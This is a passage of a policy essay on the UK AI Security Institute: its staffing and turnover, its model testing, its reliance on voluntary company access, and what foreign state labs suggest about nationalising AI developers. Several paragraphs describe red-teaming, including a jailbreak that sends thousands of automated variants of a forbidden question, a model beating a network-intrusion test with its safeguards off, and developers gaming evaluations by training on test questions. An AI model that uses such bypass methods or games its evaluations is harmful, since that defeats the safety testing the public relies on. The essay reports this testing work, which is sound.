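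Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. It plans to hire experienced researchers rather than people who still need close mentoring, and acknowledges that it may worsen a shortage by recruiting the same people as other organisations. Irving recommends the institute most strongly to experienced candidates for research director, but also to people earlier in their careers, partly because of the mentoring. If junior researchers join and organisations like Resolution later recruit them, the institute could end up training researchers for better-funded employers.

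The founders said they didn't join an AI company because they wanted to be free to raise the alarm if alignment proved too hard, and because they thought the companies' safety research had narrowed to too few approaches. They didn't make a similar argument about government. Irving had become more positive about research outside companies while at the institute. He had expected to give up technical safety work when he left DeepMind, and later called that view a mistake.

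### Turnover at the top

In August 2025 Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, also became the prime minister's adviser on AI, splitting her time between Downing Street and the institute (Markson, 2025, *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*). She held both jobs for 13 months before stepping back.

At the end of September 2026, Jade Leung gave up both her full-time roles. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) gives personal circumstances as the reason. She stayed at the institute as vice-chair, became security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, and took a part-time fellowship at the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University.

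The institute also had three directors in about a year. Its founding director, Oliver Ilott, became the science ministry's interim director general for AI in August 2025, according to his official biography, *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*. His new job included responsibility for the institute. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported that Adam Beaumont, from the intelligence agency GCHQ, would replace him. Beaumont returned to GCHQ a year later and Henry de Zoete took over, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026).

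These moves show that a successful public lab can lose its managers to the rest of the government, which may think they would be more useful in a more senior job or in Downing Street. Theories about private pay don't account for this risk. In June 2026 the institute's *About* page listed Beaumont, Leung, Irving, Summerfield and Hogarth as leaders. By late November, Beaumont, Leung and Irving had left those positions.

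Other people stayed, including Nate Burnikell. According to his official biography, *Nate Burnikell*, he was head of safety in the 2023 taskforce, later led the institute's technical research and evaluation teams, and became chief strategy officer in 2026. But he is a career civil servant, so keeping him isn't evidence that the institute can keep someone with an offer from Anthropic.

### Where known leavers went

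| Person | Role at the institute | Next position |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving | Chief scientist | Resolution (non-profit); still advising the institute |
| Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau | Alignment researchers | Resolution |
| Jade Leung | Chief technology officer | Vice-chair of the institute; part-time fellow at Hoover |
| Oliver Ilott | Founding director | Science ministry |
| Adam Beaumont | Interim director | GCHQ |
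| Brigit Goebelbecker | Strategy principal | Cooperative AI Foundation (non-profit) |
| Tom Reed | Tester of unreleased models | GovAI, a think tank, then the podcast of 80,000 Hours |

Nobody in the table went to a private AI developer, but this is only weak evidence that pay doesn't draw people away, because the table isn't a fair sample. Non-profits announce their new chief executives and podcasts introduce their hosts, while an engineer who joins OpenAI may only update an online profile. The institute could have lost 20 engineers to companies without any of them appearing in the table.

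The attrition rate, the share of technical staff who leave each year, would show how well the institute retains them, but there seems to be no public figure for it. It can't be worked out from headcount alone. The technical team grew from 23 to 100 people over 28 months, averaging about 60. If 15% had left each year, the institute would have lost about 21 people and hired about 98. If 40% had left each year, it would have lost about 57 and hired about 134. The team would have reached the same size either way, but at the higher rate most of the people there in 2026 would have had much less experience of working together.

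### Vacancies in autumn 2026

In late November 2026 the institute's *Careers* page listed no open technical roles. This could mean that the institute was fully staffed, that it had paused hiring after the government reorganisation, or that the page was incomplete.

The third explanation has some support. On 12 October the AI Security Institute's *Current openings* listed eight jobs, nearly all of them technical. Four were specific vacancies, including one for a researcher on the team that tests alignment methods by attacking them. The other four were expressions of interest, which let people register for future jobs. At least one expression of interest was still open in late November, so the institute hadn't stopped looking for technical people altogether.

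One of the institute's October invitations for expressions of interest was for a research director, the kind of person Irving had hoped would succeed him. Senior researchers are probably harder for the institute to replace than junior ones, although it may keep that invitation open all the time.

### What the record says about pay and mission

Irving and Leung had both held senior jobs at leading labs. They stayed at the institute for about two and three years respectively, and neither left for a company. This contradicts part of the theory that a state lab will fill its junior posts but lose senior researchers to companies. However, the institute did lose its most senior technical people within a few months of each other. Several of its alignment researchers went to a non-profit that had philanthropic money and could pay more than a university, so a rich non-profit can evidently be as serious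 a rival to a state lab as a company.

The prediction also depends on a government sticking to its normal pay and hiring rules. Britain instead added allowances of up to £68,525 and let the institute hire without open competitions, and the team more than quadrupled. A determined government can therefore apparently change slow hiring and rigid pay, at least for about 100 people.

The record better fits the idea that researchers accept lower pay for a mission they share. The taskforce admitted in 2023 that it couldn't match private pay, but people from OpenAI and DeepMind joined anyway. If shared mission is the reason, we would also expect staff to leave when ministers change the purpose of their work. In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which might have put off people who had joined to work on safety. But Irving stayed for more than a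 year afterwards, and wrote when he left that his reasons for joining still held.

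## What the UK AI Security Institute produces, and what it needs from companies

The AI Security Institute's researchers produce tests, software, published studies and advice to ministers, but don't train large models. By most accounts, they have done this work well. But much of it depends on AI companies giving the institute access to their models, which no British law requires.

### From taskforce to the prime minister's office

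The institute grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled in The Star that the pace of AI development surprised even the company heads. The Frontier AI Taskforce, set up that year, became the AI Safety Institute in November. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* said the institute's research should keep Britain and the world from being "caught off guard" by progress in AI, and its work would cover both safety and security.

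In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that the institute would be renamed the AI Security Institute. He wanted it to focus more on how criminals and hostile states could use AI for weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. Its purpose changed less than the new name suggests. In a letter on the institute's work, Kyle warned that risks might also come from the models themselves, and the institute still studies whether AI systems behave as intended.

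The institute joined the prime minister's office in July 2026. It has kept political support under three prime ministers from two parties. In the transcript from Byrne, Andy Burnham, the Labour prime minister, credits Sunak, a Conservative, with creating "a global asset".

The institute's annual budget of £66 million is about nine times what its American counterpart was due to receive in 2026. The Star puts total government backing at £360 million. That would fund about five and a half years at the current rate, and the institute was only two and a half years old at the time, so the total probably includes money for later years. The latest Budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), but the institute's share could be small.

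The institute's access to computing is also less than the figure of more than £1.5 billion suggests. That is the total value of two national computing programmes. The institute has priority on their machines, but it doesn't own them and other researchers need them too.

### Software, a study of persuasion and a letter

In 2024 the institute released Inspect, free software for testing AI models. Companies, governments and academics can use it to run the same test in the same way, which makes their results easier to compare. In June 2026 the institute also published parts of the other software behind its evaluations. It is unclear how many outsiders rely on Inspect for important work, which would be a better measure of its value than its public availability.

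The institute's best-known academic work is a study of political persuasion, which *Science* published in December 2025. In large experiments, the researchers measured how far conversations with chatbots changed people's political opinions. Models with extra training in persuasion were up to 51% more persuasive, but also less accurate. The 51% is a relative increase, so if an ordinary chatbot moved opinions by 6 points on a 100-point scale, the most persuasive version would move them by about 9.

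A company has little reason to publish evidence that its product could become both more manipulative and less truthful. The study therefore fits the prediction that public labs do best in research that markets underfund.

The institute also advises ministers, most visibly in the letter that de Zoete and Burnikell sent to Burnham on 29 November 2026. They wrote that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they called themselves "highly uncertain". The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes a further warning that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques "will be adequate for substantially more capable systems".

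The institute's measurements supported the letter. According to *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026), the institute had found that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months. At an eight-month doubling time, the length grows 2.8-fold in a year; at five months, it grows 5.3-fold. The strongest models since February have improved even faster.

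Burnham published the letter the next day, announced a Cabinet committee on AI and called for an international agreement. The institute clearly has influence. Its main warning is harder to assess, because a trend in hacking tasks is weak evidence of how quickly methods of controlling AI will improve.

### Finding weaknesses before release

According to *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, an article from the American think tank CEPA, the institute's researchers found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 in 2025 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all before release.

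Fixing the known weaknesses doesn't make a model safe, because testers can usually find more. In spring 2026 the institute's researchers took about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot and obtain hacking advice. They have found major gaps in every leading model they have tested. One method is to send a chatbot thousands of automated variations of a forbidden question until it answers.

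Companies evidently trust the institute with sensitive models. When Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, the institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access. It published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, which is fast for a government department. Security specialists cited the findings widely.

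### The Zero Energy test

The institute's hardest hacking test is a simulated company network called Zero Energy. In earlier exercises, the designers planted a series of weaknesses for a model to find, but Zero Energy has stronger security and no planted route, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The table gives the results reported in Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

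| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence, but they don't mean the model would always succeed. A model with a 78% chance of succeeding on each run would pass all 12 about 5% of the time. The contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model from the same company that failed every attempt, is more informative.

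The test conditions made the task easier than a real attack. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Turning off the safeguards was reasonable, since the institute wanted to know what the model could do if someone got around them. The lack of defenders matters more for predicting real attacks, because a company that noticed an intruder during those 15 hours could cut off the intruder's access.

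The Zero Energy test took five months to design, build and secure, and both Astra models beat it the first time the institute tested them. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, said his team had expected it to last much longer. If the length of tasks models can manage doubles in under five months, a test built for today's models will be too easy by the time it is ready. The institute has to design tests for models that don't exist yet, and a government body that builds them slowly would quickly become useless.

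### What the institute can't demand

The Zero Energy test depended on OpenAI's help. From 10 to 13 November, the institute tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without its hacking safeguards. Only OpenAI could have supplied that version, because the model isn't open-weight. OpenAI launched the model about a week later, and the institute published its results on 1 December. Early access can therefore help a developer before launch without warning the public.

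The institute's access to companies' models seems to have improved without a law requiring it. In 2024, according to Computer Weekly, a parliamentary committee was worried by reports that the institute couldn't get some models before release, despite promises developers had made at the 2023 summit. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that by July 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had told Parliament that the institute was receiving recent frontier models early from developers including Google DeepMind.

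MPs still think the arrangement is fragile. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) calls the institute's work "invaluable" but notes that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee early access or the disclosure of incidents. It also doesn't guarantee that a company will act if the institute thinks a model is more dangerous than the company does. The company could release the model anyway, and the institute would have no power to stop it.

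The government promised to give the institute a basis in law when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. In November 2026, the committee still listed the lack of legal powers to obtain models as one of ten gaps in British policy. The campaign group ControlAI wants to turn the institute into an independent regulator that can enforce safety standards.

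Defenders of the current system think cooperation gets results. Narayan told Computer Weekly that working directly with developers lets the government find and fix weaknesses before many people use a model. The GPT-5 case supports him. But OpenAI was evidently able to fix those weaknesses and still launch the model, so the case doesn't show what a company would do if the institute advised it to cancel a release.

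Legal powers would solve only part of the problem, because most leading developers are in the United States or China, outside British jurisdiction. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it would have much less control over a model that an American company used only internally. A hostile regulator might also lose some of the informal help the institute gets now.

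The institute also has limited knowledge of how companies train their models. It says it has privileged access to companies' "development approaches", but The Star reports that the institute's researchers aren't told how the top models are trained. Both could be true if companies explain their safety methods but keep their data and training recipes secret.

Testing has limits that better access wouldn't remove. In May 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, argued that evaluations can't establish whether a product is safe in real conditions, and that developers can game them by training on the test questions, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*. It has since called the AI Security Institute's work "world-leading". Both views can hold, because the AI Security Institute can be very good at testing even if testing leaves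 important questions open.

The institute also shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies. Some secrecy is sensible, since detailed instructions for extracting a weapons recipe would help people who wanted one. But secrecy makes independent scrutiny more important, and Parliament has had trouble scrutinising the institute. In September 2026, Byrne (2026) complained to de Zoete that a July request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months, and that the institute had then offered a date when MPs were away. The institute did give evidence the following month, on the same day as OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind.

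### The Alan Turing Institute's troubles

Britain's other national AI institute, the Alan Turing Institute, has had a much worse few years. The government founded it in 2015 for research in data science, and later added AI. It is a charity and a joint venture, set up by a public research council and five universities. Eight more universities joined in 2018.

In 2023 the Turing adopted a strategy focused on health, the environment and national security. In October 2024 it began a redundancy process that affected about 140 of its 440 staff. Two months later, 93 employees told the board they had no confidence in the institute's leaders, citing the job cuts, a lack of direction and poor decisions.

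Kyle then demanded new leaders and a new focus on defence and national security, and warned that the government might review the institute's long-term funding. In August 2025, staff complained to the Charity Commission about governance and internal culture. The chief executive, Jean Innes, announced the next month that she was leaving. The commission closed the case in March 2026 after giving the trustees formal advice, and did not open a statutory inquiry.

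The main public funder, UK Research and Innovation, was still unhappy with the Alan Turing Institute in April 2026, when its review found the institute weak on strategy and value for money. George Williamson, who came from a government agency that develops technology for the intelligence services, was due to start as chief executive in May 2026, so it is too early to judge the institute's turn to defence.

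| | AI Security Institute | Alan Turing Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Part of the government | Charity and joint venture |
| Main task | Test advanced AI and advise ministers | Research in data science and AI; more defence work since 2025 |
| Public money | £66 million a year | £100 million over five years from the 2024 Budget, plus other grants |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff in 2026 | 440 in total in 2024 |
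| Top of an advertised senior technical salary range | £145,000 | £115,000 |

The difference in mandate is probably the most important. The AI Security Institute works mainly for one customer, the British government, on a fairly narrow set of risks. The Turing had to satisfy 13 universities, a research council, ministers and corporate partners while working on subjects from medicine to climate change. This fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's prediction that an organisation with many goals will have weaker incentives. The Turing can still do good work on a well-defined problem. Its project on AI for air traffic control, with the controller NATS and the University of Exeter, won an engineering award in 2025.

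Funding and salaries may also have helped the AI Security Institute. The Turing began with £42 million from the government for its first five years and £5 million from each of its five founding universities. The AI Security Institute gets about the same total, £67 million, every year. It can also pay its most senior researchers more, although higher salaries wouldn't have settled a dispute about the Turing's direction.

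Leadership is harder to assess. The AI Security Institute had three directors in about a year without a public revolt, so frequent changes at the top don't by themselves explain the Alan Turing Institute's problems. A growing organisation has fewer reasons for conflict than one that is cutting jobs. The AI Security Institute hasn't yet had to cut a large part of its staff, and it could look much less successful after a few years of shrinking budgets.

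Ministers can direct the AI Security Institute themselves, while Kyle had to put pressure on the Turing through its funding. The institute under closer political control got better results, perhaps because ministers knew what they wanted from it and gave it unusual freedom over hiring.

### From testing models to training them

The AI Security Institute's record shows that a government team can do difficult technical work quickly, and that leading companies will act on what it finds. A state developer would need that skill and speed, but training a model costs far more than testing one. At the median costs, the 23 successful Zero Energy runs used about $7,000 of computing. Most of the expense was presumably the five months that people spent building the network. A large training run costs millions of dollars, even for a low-cost developer like DeepSeek.

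The public computers available to the institute wouldn't close that gap. Isambard-AI, a British supercomputer with the computing power of about 5,400 Nvidia H100s, would take roughly 140 days to repeat the training run that OpenAI did for GPT-4 in 2022, even with no other users.

Years of testing models also don't teach the institute's staff everything they would need to build one. They learn where finished models fail, which is useful for safety training. But if companies keep their training methods secret, the staff learn much less about choosing data, keeping thousands of chips running, or deciding which failed experiments to retry.

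The institute might also lose its access to unreleased models if it began developing its own. OpenAI and Anthropic grant that access partly because the institute has no competing product, and they would have good reason to hesitate if the same government owned a rival developer.

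## How far the foreign record applies to a nationalised AI developer

Most current proposals for a publicly controlled AI developer are American, but the United States has never had one, so both supporters and critics look to labs abroad. The usefulness of that evidence depends on the proposal. A government that seized OpenAI would face different problems from one hiring its first ten researchers. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* warns that the word "nationalization" can obscure as much as it clarifies.

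### Four proposals

The most direct proposal is to take over an existing company. Schneier and Sanders (2026) propose this in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, but only if the two companies fail in the financial markets. National labs would then take over their research, and public utilities would run the computers. Staff would get civil service pay, and anyone unhappy with it could leave. Ackerman (October 2026) called for a takeover in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, arguing that oligarchs shouldn't control a weapon of mass destruction.

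A government could also build a new lab. Sitaraman and Pascal (2024), in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, want the American government to own data centres, train its own models and employ AI specialists alongside private companies. They think this would make the government less dependent on companies with mixed motives, and would pay for safety research that the private sector neglects.

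In "The Project", part IV of *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the American government would have some kind of project to build human-level AI. He expected a joint project, closer to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing than to literal nationalisation. The leading labs would merge their efforts, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) examines how to set up such a project and protect it from spies and saboteurs.

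*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes a possible legal route to an effective ban on frontier training runs outside the government's own project. The Defense Production Act lets the president control the distribution of essential supplies and compel companies to accept defence contracts, and the government could use these powers to take most of the available chips.

The remaining proposal is for the state to buy or receive shares. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own 50% of the major AI companies (CEI, *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI*). In June 2026 President Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI*, 2026). A month later OpenAI's Sam Altman reportedly suggested that leading AI companies give the government 5% (Moon, *OpenAI reportedly wants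 all AI companies to give the US government*, 2026). David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, called Sanders's plan a "stupidity tax" (Ma, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*, 2026).

Senator Sanders's argument is mainly about who should get the profits. In an article quoted by Fortune (2026), he wrote that companies had built AI from the public's books, art and research without paying for them. The quality of foreign state labs does not affect that argument, but it matters if public shares also give officials control.

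### Three readings of the record

Critics can cite this record to argue that states cannot run frontier labs. Governments with very different political systems, budgets and chips have backed AI labs, and none of these labs has led the field. A shortage of money or hardware doesn't explain every case. China Telecom trained a model with about twice the compute used for DeepSeek's V3, but the model did worse on most tests. Beijing's academy had China's leading large-model project in 2021, but its former researchers built their best models at private companies.

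R Street, an American think tank, argues that central control makes new discoveries less likely because bureaucracies are good at preserving existing structures. Governments may also be too slow. In *A critique of the call for public AI*, Lockwood (2024), who works in AI infrastructure, complains that papers written from the government's perspective often contain ideas six months out of date. That is about the same as the gap between the best American and Chinese models on hacking tests.

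But most private developers haven't led the field either. If a private developer has a 3% chance of reaching the frontier, ten state labs with the same chance would all fail 74% of the time (0.97¹⁰), so ten failures wouldn't show much. Someone who initially thought state labs were equally likely to be as able as private ones or completely unable to reach the frontier should raise the probability of "unable" only from 50% to 58%. The table gives the result under other assumptions.

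| Chance that a private developer reaches the frontier | After ten state labs fail | After two state labs fail |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 58% | 52% |
| 20% | 90% | 61% |

Only a few state labs have seriously tried to build a leading general model, so the right-hand column is probably closer to the truth. The Chinese labs also worked under similar rules and chip shortages, which makes their failures less independent. Comparisons that take compute into account are better evidence, because a lab doesn't have to reach the frontier to do well in them. Falcon-180B scored below Llama 2-70B despite using more than four times as much compute.

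Supporters of public labs can reply that no government has really tried. The largest state training run whose total compute is known, for TeleChat2-115B, used about a quarter of the compute that GPT-4 needed in 2022. The Beijing academy borrowed its researchers from universities, and Zhejiang Lab's best-known project is a network of satellites. Sitaraman and Parek (2025) compared nine governments' programmes in *The Global Rise of Public AI*. They note that public models such as Falcon serve people whom the market is unlikely to serve, and that the models' long-term competitiveness "remains to be seen". Sitaraman and Pascal cite the Manhattan Project, the Apollo programme, the internet and Operation Warp Speed as examples of what a determined state can do.

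These examples are all successes, so they can't show how often large government projects fail. Warp Speed also paid companies to develop Covid vaccines, which makes it a better argument for public funding than for a public lab. Even the Manhattan Project started badly. Aschenbrenner recounts that the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000, and that his colleague Leo Szilard thought official slowness had delayed the project by at least a year, which is longer than K2 Horizon's estimated lag.

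The small budgets may also be part of the problem with public ownership. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute stopped training models on Falcon-180B's scale after 2023. If governments tend to lose interest after one expensive model, the same could happen with a nationalised company.

A more moderate reading is that states do better as evaluators, funders and owners of computers. Britain's AI Security Institute found weaknesses in GPT-5 that OpenAI fixed before release, Peng Cheng Laboratory gave Huawei a large machine to train on, and the Beijing academy gave future founders experience. This reading has the most direct support, but all three roles depend on private developers.

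HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promises Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab £100 million of public money, plus up to £200 million in credits for using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The lab could do valuable work, but it will depend on companies whose models another part of the government tests.

The moderate reading also doesn't address the objection to private control itself. Aschenbrenner writes that he is "under no illusions about the government" and generally favours the private sector. He wants a government project because he thinks no chief executive should command what could become the most powerful weapon in the world. That argument doesn't depend on how well state labs have performed so far.

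### What a seized company would keep

A nationalised OpenAI or Anthropic would start with a frontier model, staff who had trained several, and paying customers. No state lab in the record had all of these. The company wouldn't need to spend months learning to keep a large training run stable, as GLM-130B's developers did, or rely on another firm's engineers, as Peng Cheng Laboratory did.

The government would get few chips, however, because both companies rent almost all of their computing power. It would take over the rental contracts and have to pay the bills. Anthropic's reported commitment to SpaceX alone is about $15 billion a year, or 7.5% of the $200 billion that Schneier and Sanders give for the federal research portfolio.

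The staff might also leave. The AI Security Institute's success at hiring tells us little about this risk, because its researchers chose to work for a government and the staff of a nationalised company didn't. Suppose a company has 500 researchers, and moving to civil service pay would cost 450 of them $200,000 a year and the other 50 $1 million. Suppose also that they value public service at $200,000 a year on average, with values spread exponentially as in the earlier hiring example. About 166 of the 450 would stay, and probably none of the 50. The lab would still have a larger technical team than the AI Security Institute, but it would probably have lost its highest-paid researchers.

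The result would be different after a market crash, which is when Schneier and Sanders would act. If private offers fell until everyone's pay gap was $50,000, about 390 of the 500 would stay. The foreign labs recruited during a boom, so an estimate of departures based on their experience is probably too high for a crash. It may be too low if a government seized a healthy company while its rivals were still hiring.

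An inherited lead would also hide these losses for a while. Suppose the nationalised lab starts level with the frontier but then improves at only a fraction *r* of the frontier's speed. After *t* months it is (1 − *r*)*t* months behind. If open-weight models stay seven months behind the frontier, they catch up with the lab after

7 / (1 − *r*) months

At half the frontier's speed, that takes 14 months, and at 80% it takes almost three years. So a takeover could look successful for a year or more after the lab had lost its ability to compete.

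### A new lab or a joint project

The foreign record applies most directly to a lab built from scratch. K2 Horizon suggests that a well-funded state institute can train a competitive open model, perhaps six to ten months behind the frontier. An American state lab could probably do at least as well, because it could recruit from a much larger pool of experienced researchers nearby.

A lab with that lag could still provide useful models for hospitals and government agencies. But one of Sitaraman and Pascal's arguments requires the public lab to be ahead. They want public employees to be the first to encounter any dangerous new capabilities, in a closed, classified facility. If the public lab were six months behind, a company's engineers would encounter them first.

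The nearest foreign parallel to a joint project is Peng Cheng Laboratory's work with Huawei and Baidu, in which the state supplied a computer and the companies did much of the engineering. Huawei later trained far larger models than any the lab has documented. Under Aschenbrenner's plan, the leading companies would merge their efforts, so they might not be able to go on to train larger models on their own, as Huawei did.

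If the government also used its control of chips to stop rival training runs, no private American developer would remain at the frontier, and the project could be compared only with foreign competitors. The project's models could be the best in the country and still be worse than those that competing companies would have built.

Aschenbrenner also expects extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. The three-year stay that some Chinese state labs require of recruits from abroad is a much weaker restriction, and the AI Security Institute's staff can leave when they like, so neither record can show who would accept work at a closed site. Strict rules might keep a team together long enough to build several models, which the Beijing academy never did, or they might deter the best candidates.

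### Shareholding and Britain's Sovereign AI Fund

The state's stakes in DeepSeek are too small and too recent to show how public shareholding affects a developer. China Telecom is better evidence about state control, but it is a phone company run by party-appointed managers. Sitaraman and Parek doubt that other countries can copy the Chinese and Emirati mix of state and business unless their governments already control major companies or their political leaders invest in them.

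Britain has chosen to buy small stakes in many companies. Its technology secretary launched the £500 million Sovereign AI Fund in April 2026. In *Tech Secretary launches Sovereign AI*, Kendall (2026) promised that the fund would work at "the speed of VC, not the traditional pace of government". An investment committee chooses the companies without interference from ministers, and the companies' foreign recruits can get a visa decision within one working day. These rules address two weaknesses that theory predicts for public labs: political choice of projects and slow hiring.

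According to the UK Sovereign AI Fund's *Backing British AI Startups*, the fund invests £1–10 million at a time and offers each start-up up to 1 million chip-hours on public supercomputers. If the chips are about as fast as Nvidia's H100, the full allocation is 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations, about two-thirds of the main training run for the largest K2 Horizon model. That is generous for a young company, but only about an eighteenth of the computation needed for GPT-4.

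The Sovereign AI Fund has little influence over its best-known investment, Ineffable Intelligence. The company, founded by the former DeepMind researcher David Silver, raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion, Muvija M reported for Reuters. American venture capital firms led the round. The British Business Bank, another public investor, put in $20 million, or 0.4% of the company's value. If the fund added its usual maximum of £10 million, the two would together own less than 0.7%. The same £10 million would buy about 3% of a smaller company such as the defence start-up Agon, which the fund backed in November.

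The Budget added £140 million to the fund, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence* (2026). The total of £640 million, about $870 million, could have funded a lab with DeepSeek's estimated spending for roughly two to three years. Britain is instead spreading the money across many companies, including the chipmaker Fractile, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026). Even if most of them fail, one large success could make up for the losses.

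The fund is too new to judge by its returns. Even if Ineffable builds an excellent model, that will be evidence that officials can pick a good investment, but it won't show that they could manage its researchers. The fund is also too small to buy much of an established developer. Its $870 million would buy less than 0.1% of a company valued at $1 trillion, while the 5% that Altman reportedly suggested would be worth $50 billion.

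### How governments choose labs, and what they keep secret

Governments often found AI labs when companies have left a gap, as with models for Emirati Arabic or Romansh, or when their country has fallen behind. The United States has the strongest private developers, so it has had less reason to build a state lab. Comparing foreign state labs with OpenAI therefore partly compares other countries with the United States, which makes public ownership look worse than it is.

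Publicity may make the foreign labs look better than they are, because officials who set up a lab have good reason to announce its best results and let weak projects disappear quietly. Some of the record is also secret, so a classified lab could have done better or worse than any public one without outsiders knowing.

The record also lacks more ordinary information, such as the AI Security Institute's attrition rate, which would help in estimating how many people a nationalised company could keep.

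### A fairer test

To test a new lab fairly, a government would give it the single task of matching the best private models and let it pay market salaries. The government would also have to fund training runs as large as a chosen private rival's for at least three generations of models, because the Beijing academy and Falcon both faltered after an impressive start. Independent testers would then compare the lab's models with the rival's on questions that neither developer had seen.

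Repeating GPT-4's training run would take about 18 million H100-hours, or $36 million at an assumed $2 an hour. Matching today's best models would cost far more, and salaries and failed experiments would add to the cost.

A takeover needs a different test, which compares the company before and after with similar companies that stayed private:

effect = (change in the nationalised company's lag) − (change in the private companies' lag)

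If the nationalised company went from one month behind the frontier to six, while the private companies it is compared with went from two to four, the takeover set it back three months. This estimate depends heavily on which private companies are chosen. Schneier and Sanders's plan would have the government take over companies that were already failing, so a fair comparison would use other failing companies, not a healthy one such as Google.

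No current programme meets these conditions. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* reports that the Trump administration is pushing America's national laboratories to work with frontier AI companies. Such partnerships don't test whether the government could run the developer itself. The European Union's planned gigafactories would provide plenty of computing power, but the plan doesn't create a state lab to use it to match OpenAI.

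The closest foreign comparison to a nationalised AI developer is the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi, which made K2 Horizon. It trains general models from scratch on Nvidia chips, has produced more than one generation, and publishes enough for outsiders to check its work. But training its largest model took only about a twelfth of the compute used for GPT-4. Abu Dhabi would have to pay for much larger training runs before the institute could show whether a state lab can compete at the frontier.
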